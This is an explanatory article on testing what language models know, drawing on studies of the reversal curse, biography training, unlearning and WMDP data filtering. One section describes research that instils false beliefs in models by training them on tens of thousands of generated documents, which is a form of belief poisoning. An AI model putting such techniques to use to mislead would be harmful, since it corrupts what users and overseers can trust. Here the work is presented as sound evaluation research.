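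The newer tests also lack the protection that Li and colleagues built in. In 10 of the 12, the consistent reply is "yes", even when the question is whether something is an invalid example. A model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score on those 10.

This could help explain the study's main finding. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared consistency with how often models repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had identified. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). A model that approves too readily could appear consistent and also repeat mistakes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from real consistency. The link also held only between the ten models, since within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it.

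### Missing knowledge or failure to apply it

*CORE* (2025) reverses the order of the tasks, starting with mathematics exercises that a model has failed and asking it to describe the concept behind each. The model could usually do this correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, could state the rational root theorem, which narrows down the possible fractional solutions of an equation. But someone who understands a concept can still fail a hard exercise, so interpreting the result requires a comparison in which only the difficulty of applying the concept changes.

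*KLEAR* (2026) uses Korean questions that require the same knowledge at three levels of application. Among the errors of three Korean models, the share that came from failing to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% at the lowest level to 76.9% at the highest, while the share that came from missing knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%.

The study then supplied the knowledge in the prompt. At the middle level, this brought all but one of the eight models to between 83% and 100%. At the highest level, they still scored only 63–94%. Adding a statement of how to apply the knowledge raised every model's score there by another 3 to 15 points. Supplying the knowledge is a cleaner test than asking for a definition first, because lack of knowledge can't explain the errors that remain.

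An evaluator can also leave out definitions and test each concept with many different tasks. ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, does this for 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes ten tasks per concept, each with three test grids. It also sorts the rules behind models' answers into intended and unintended ones, because a model can produce the right grid using a rule unrelated to the concept.

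Success varies widely between concepts. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 80% on puzzles about centres but 44% on those about "same and different". An average over all the concepts would hide that difference.

For the physics test, the evaluator could add the correct definition to the prompt and retest the model on the 45 situations it misjudged. Suppose the model now gets 15 of them right, but gets only 6 right when retested without the definition. The definition then probably accounts for about nine of the corrections. In the 30 cases that remain wrong, the model couldn't apply the definition even when given it, unless the label is mistaken.

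## Trying the tests on models whose training is known

When two checks on an ordinary model disagree, an evaluator can't tell which is right, because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a fact to a model's training or keeping it out. If they invent the fact they add, the model can't have learned it anywhere else. An above-chance score on a fact they kept out must come from something other than knowing it.

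Putting a fact in the training text doesn't guarantee that the model learned it, so a low score could be a correct result or a failure of the test. Facts withheld from the training text are a more dependable check on the test, as long as the researchers actually removed them.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences began with the name, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others began with the description, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". There were 30 facts of each type, each in 30 wordings. The model then answered new questions in both directions:

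| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

The model might have learned the names without being able to produce them, so the researchers also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so scoring the text of each name would also have missed the fact. Showing the model a list of names might have helped, but the researchers did not do so in this comparison.

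If the prompt contains the fact in one order, a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse it, so the failure isn't one of logic.

Testing with rephrased questions alone would have overstated the model's understanding, because it got 96.7% of newly worded questions right when the order matched its training. Only a question that reversed that order showed how narrow its knowledge was. On the physics test, an evaluator could ask for the unit of electrical resistance and also ask what an ohm measures.

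Results on real people are less clear. GPT-4 identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. They call this evidence tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained. A little-known parent's name may also be a poorer cue than a celebrity's, regardless of which name came first in the training data.

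Later work shows that the problem depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed version. These models did far better on reversed facts than models trained the usual way with the same amount of compute. An evaluator therefore has to test each model in both directions instead of assuming it will fail.

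### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. The researchers then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

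With one biography per person, the model could predict the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions. It got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points, and the birth date always came straight after the name. More varied training text made a huge difference:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
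|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, when it became almost perfect. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer as soon as the person's name appeared. The first model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, which a question containing only the name doesn't supply.

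Asking the model to continue its training text would have been misleading, because the model would have passed with almost no usable knowledge. Direct questions gave the right result. A benchmark question that leaks into training data in only one wording may resemble the single biographies, so rewording it should expose the memorisation. But a widely copied question may have appeared in many forms, and rewording it might not expose the memorisation.

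But a low score on direct questions doesn't prove that the facts are absent from the model. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model learned from the questions first and then connected them with the biographies. Both models were trained on the same biographies, so the gap between 9.7% and 86.6% comes from when the researchers introduced the questions.

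Variety in training helps only if it covers what the test requires. Berglund and colleagues' 30 wordings didn't help with reversed questions because all 30 put the name and description in the same order. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and points out that they have another advantage, because none of the facts can be inferred from the others. A right answer therefore reflects recall rather than reasoning.

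### False facts taught through documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models accept 24 false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, they compared three methods: stating the fact in the prompt, editing the parameters associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 documents that treated it as true. A language model wrote these documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

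The direct tests were open questions about the fact and multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option. The indirect tests never mentioned the fact. For the cake example, models had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and the researchers left out unclear responses.

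Open questions and multiple choice gave similar results, so removing the answer options added little in this case. In a harder and more informative version of multiple choice, the model read full descriptions of two worlds, one where the fact was true and one where it was false, and had to choose which was right. Models that had accepted blatantly false facts in the simpler formats often rejected them in this one.

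Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were, from paraphrases of one description to many kinds of document. Greater variety barely affected the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the facts in indirect tests. A correct direct answer was therefore little evidence that a model would use the fact, just as a correct definition is little evidence that a model can apply a concept.

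Indirect tests could mislead too. Models that had only read the false fact in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but they often abandoned it when another model argued against it, whereas most models trained on documents defended it. In another experiment, a model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on multiple-choice and open questions, but did badly when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning.

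Models accepted some facts in one situation but not in another. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text. An evaluator who only gave the model physics problems would have concluded that it had fully accepted the law.

Tests that challenge a model's answers need a control. Models trained on a false fact often stopped stating it when a simulated web search returned a detailed account contradicting it. But the original model also stopped stating true facts when the search results supported the false version, and for most types of fact it did so about as often. Changing an answer to match a search result is therefore weak evidence that training never really instilled the false fact.

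Testers also need the original model as a baseline. Some of the false facts concerned events after its training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. The original model already tended to favour the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. A high score on those facts after training is therefore weak evidence that the training had an effect.

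*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the same effect without training a separate model for each fact. It trained models on documents that matched whatever facts the prompt listed. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still abandoned those facts when challenged repeatedly more than models trained on a single fact did.

In these experiments, the researchers know what they taught the model, and they can rule out the claim that it uses the fact consistently. None of the experiments shows what a model really believes, if "believes" is even the right word.

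### Knowledge kept out of training

Developers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to check whether a model lacks knowledge that is related to dangerous work but not dangerous in itself. The benchmark's biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and others of the same design on text from which they had removed documents about these topics. Their keyword filter caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled sample.

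The researchers also looked for shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, so the researchers scored the other 868 separately:

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
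| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The two subsets imply 39.3% overall for the stronger filter, so one of its figures must be slightly off.)

Comparing the score with chance would have badly misled an evaluator. The model scored 39.9%, which is 12 standard deviations above the 25% expected from guessing, though it had read almost nothing about these topics. Always picking the longest option would have scored higher.

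Removing the shortcut questions helped less than we might expect. The models trained on filtered data still scored at least six standard deviations above chance on the remaining 868 questions. Their margin above chance was roughly half the unfiltered model's, both on the full test and on the 868. As with the Ukrainian judges' exam, removing questions that models can answer from the choices alone removes only the clues those models can use. General knowledge of biology may also have helped, and the data filter may have missed some relevant documents.

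The version without options gave the clearest result. O'Brien and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, corrected for length, on 1,076 questions that make sense without the options shown. The models could not compare the options, so clues such as relative length were much less useful. The filtered models scored about 25%, the same as chance, and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%.

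But a chance score in this format wouldn't prove ignorance on its own. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% without options. Some of that drop probably reflects knowledge the model has but doesn't show in this format, as happened with strong models on school science questions. The chance score is convincing here because a model of the same design, trained on the missing documents, did better in the same format.

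Two controls support this reading. The researchers further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the gap. The filtered models also did well on a separate set of questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could understand the material.

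In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology text full of deliberate errors, hoping to lower their scores further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit the test's clues. If so, a model's score on this benchmark can rise without the model learning any of the facts.

A model that never learned the subject provides a better baseline than 1/k. If a developer trained a copy of the physics model without any physics text, and the copy scored 40% on the 200 questions, the original model's rescaled score would be (62 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.37, not 0.49. The copy might also lack related knowledge, such as what air pressure is, so 40% could be a little too low. Few evaluators can afford to train such a copy, but a choices-only test is a cheap, rough substitute.

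### Knowledge removed after training

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge without harming the rest of what it knows. An evaluator can conclude too early that the knowledge is gone, or mistake a model's use of shortcuts for remaining knowledge.

The first mistake is easy to make with multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, notes that a model may choose wrongly because it has lost the knowledge, because the training merely changed which option it ranks first, or because it can no longer write coherent text. The study therefore also scores open-ended answers.

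Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage to the rest of the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) observes that models can still do well on MMLU after losing the ability to write fluently, because the scoring depends only on which option the model rates most likely. It recommends against using MMLU to judge whether a model is still useful.

Rephrasing test questions is a good way to expose incomplete removal. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on reworded versions of those questions, so they had mostly learned to fail particular questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) similarly finds that unlearning looks much more effective when it uses the same question-and-answer pairs as the test than when it uses plain sentences.

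Free responses reveal more than multiple-choice answers, but only if they are graded on meaning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which automatic measures indicate that a model has unlearned information it still gives in other words. Answer matching would be more likely to catch this.

Averaging over wordings can hide the problem again. *Unlearning That Lasts* averages over paraphrases for knowledge the model should keep, but uses the worst case for knowledge it should have lost. Suppose the physics model is meant to have forgotten why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but explains it correctly for one of ten wordings of the question. That one explanation is strong evidence that the knowledge is still there, even though an average of 10% would suggest the model had forgotten it. The worst-case rule needs free responses, because a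 model guessing among four options each time would get at least one of the ten right 94% of the time.

Evaluators can make the opposite mistake if they give a model that has undergone unlearning some extra practice and treat a higher score as proof that the knowledge survived. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this assumption on Phi-1.5 with multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. The model was built before these authors were invented, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. Practice on up to 500 of the questions still significantly raised its score on the others, which the paper describes as about different people. The model must have learned something about how the questions were written. Giving the same practice to a model that never had the knowledge would show how much of a gain to discount.

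The format can even affect which unlearning method looks better. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, two methods slightly reduced how often a model chose the right letter. When the model had to write the answer, one method reduced its success and the other increased it. In another comparison, a model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when it chose a letter but 26.3% when the researchers checked its written answers. Neither figure shows exactly what the model still knew, since the first may include answers reached through shortcuts and the second may miss knowledge that the model couldn't express. The researchers recommend reporting results for every format.

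Even a multiple-choice score near chance may not mean that unlearning has simply removed the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter model that fell from 64.4% to 29.9% on the same biology questions after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had seen very little of the material in training, scored about 40%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model that had only lost the knowledge should have been able to use the same clues as the filtered models and score about as well. A score ten points lower suggests that the unlearning also disrupted how the model answers questions on this subject, or taught it to avoid the right options.
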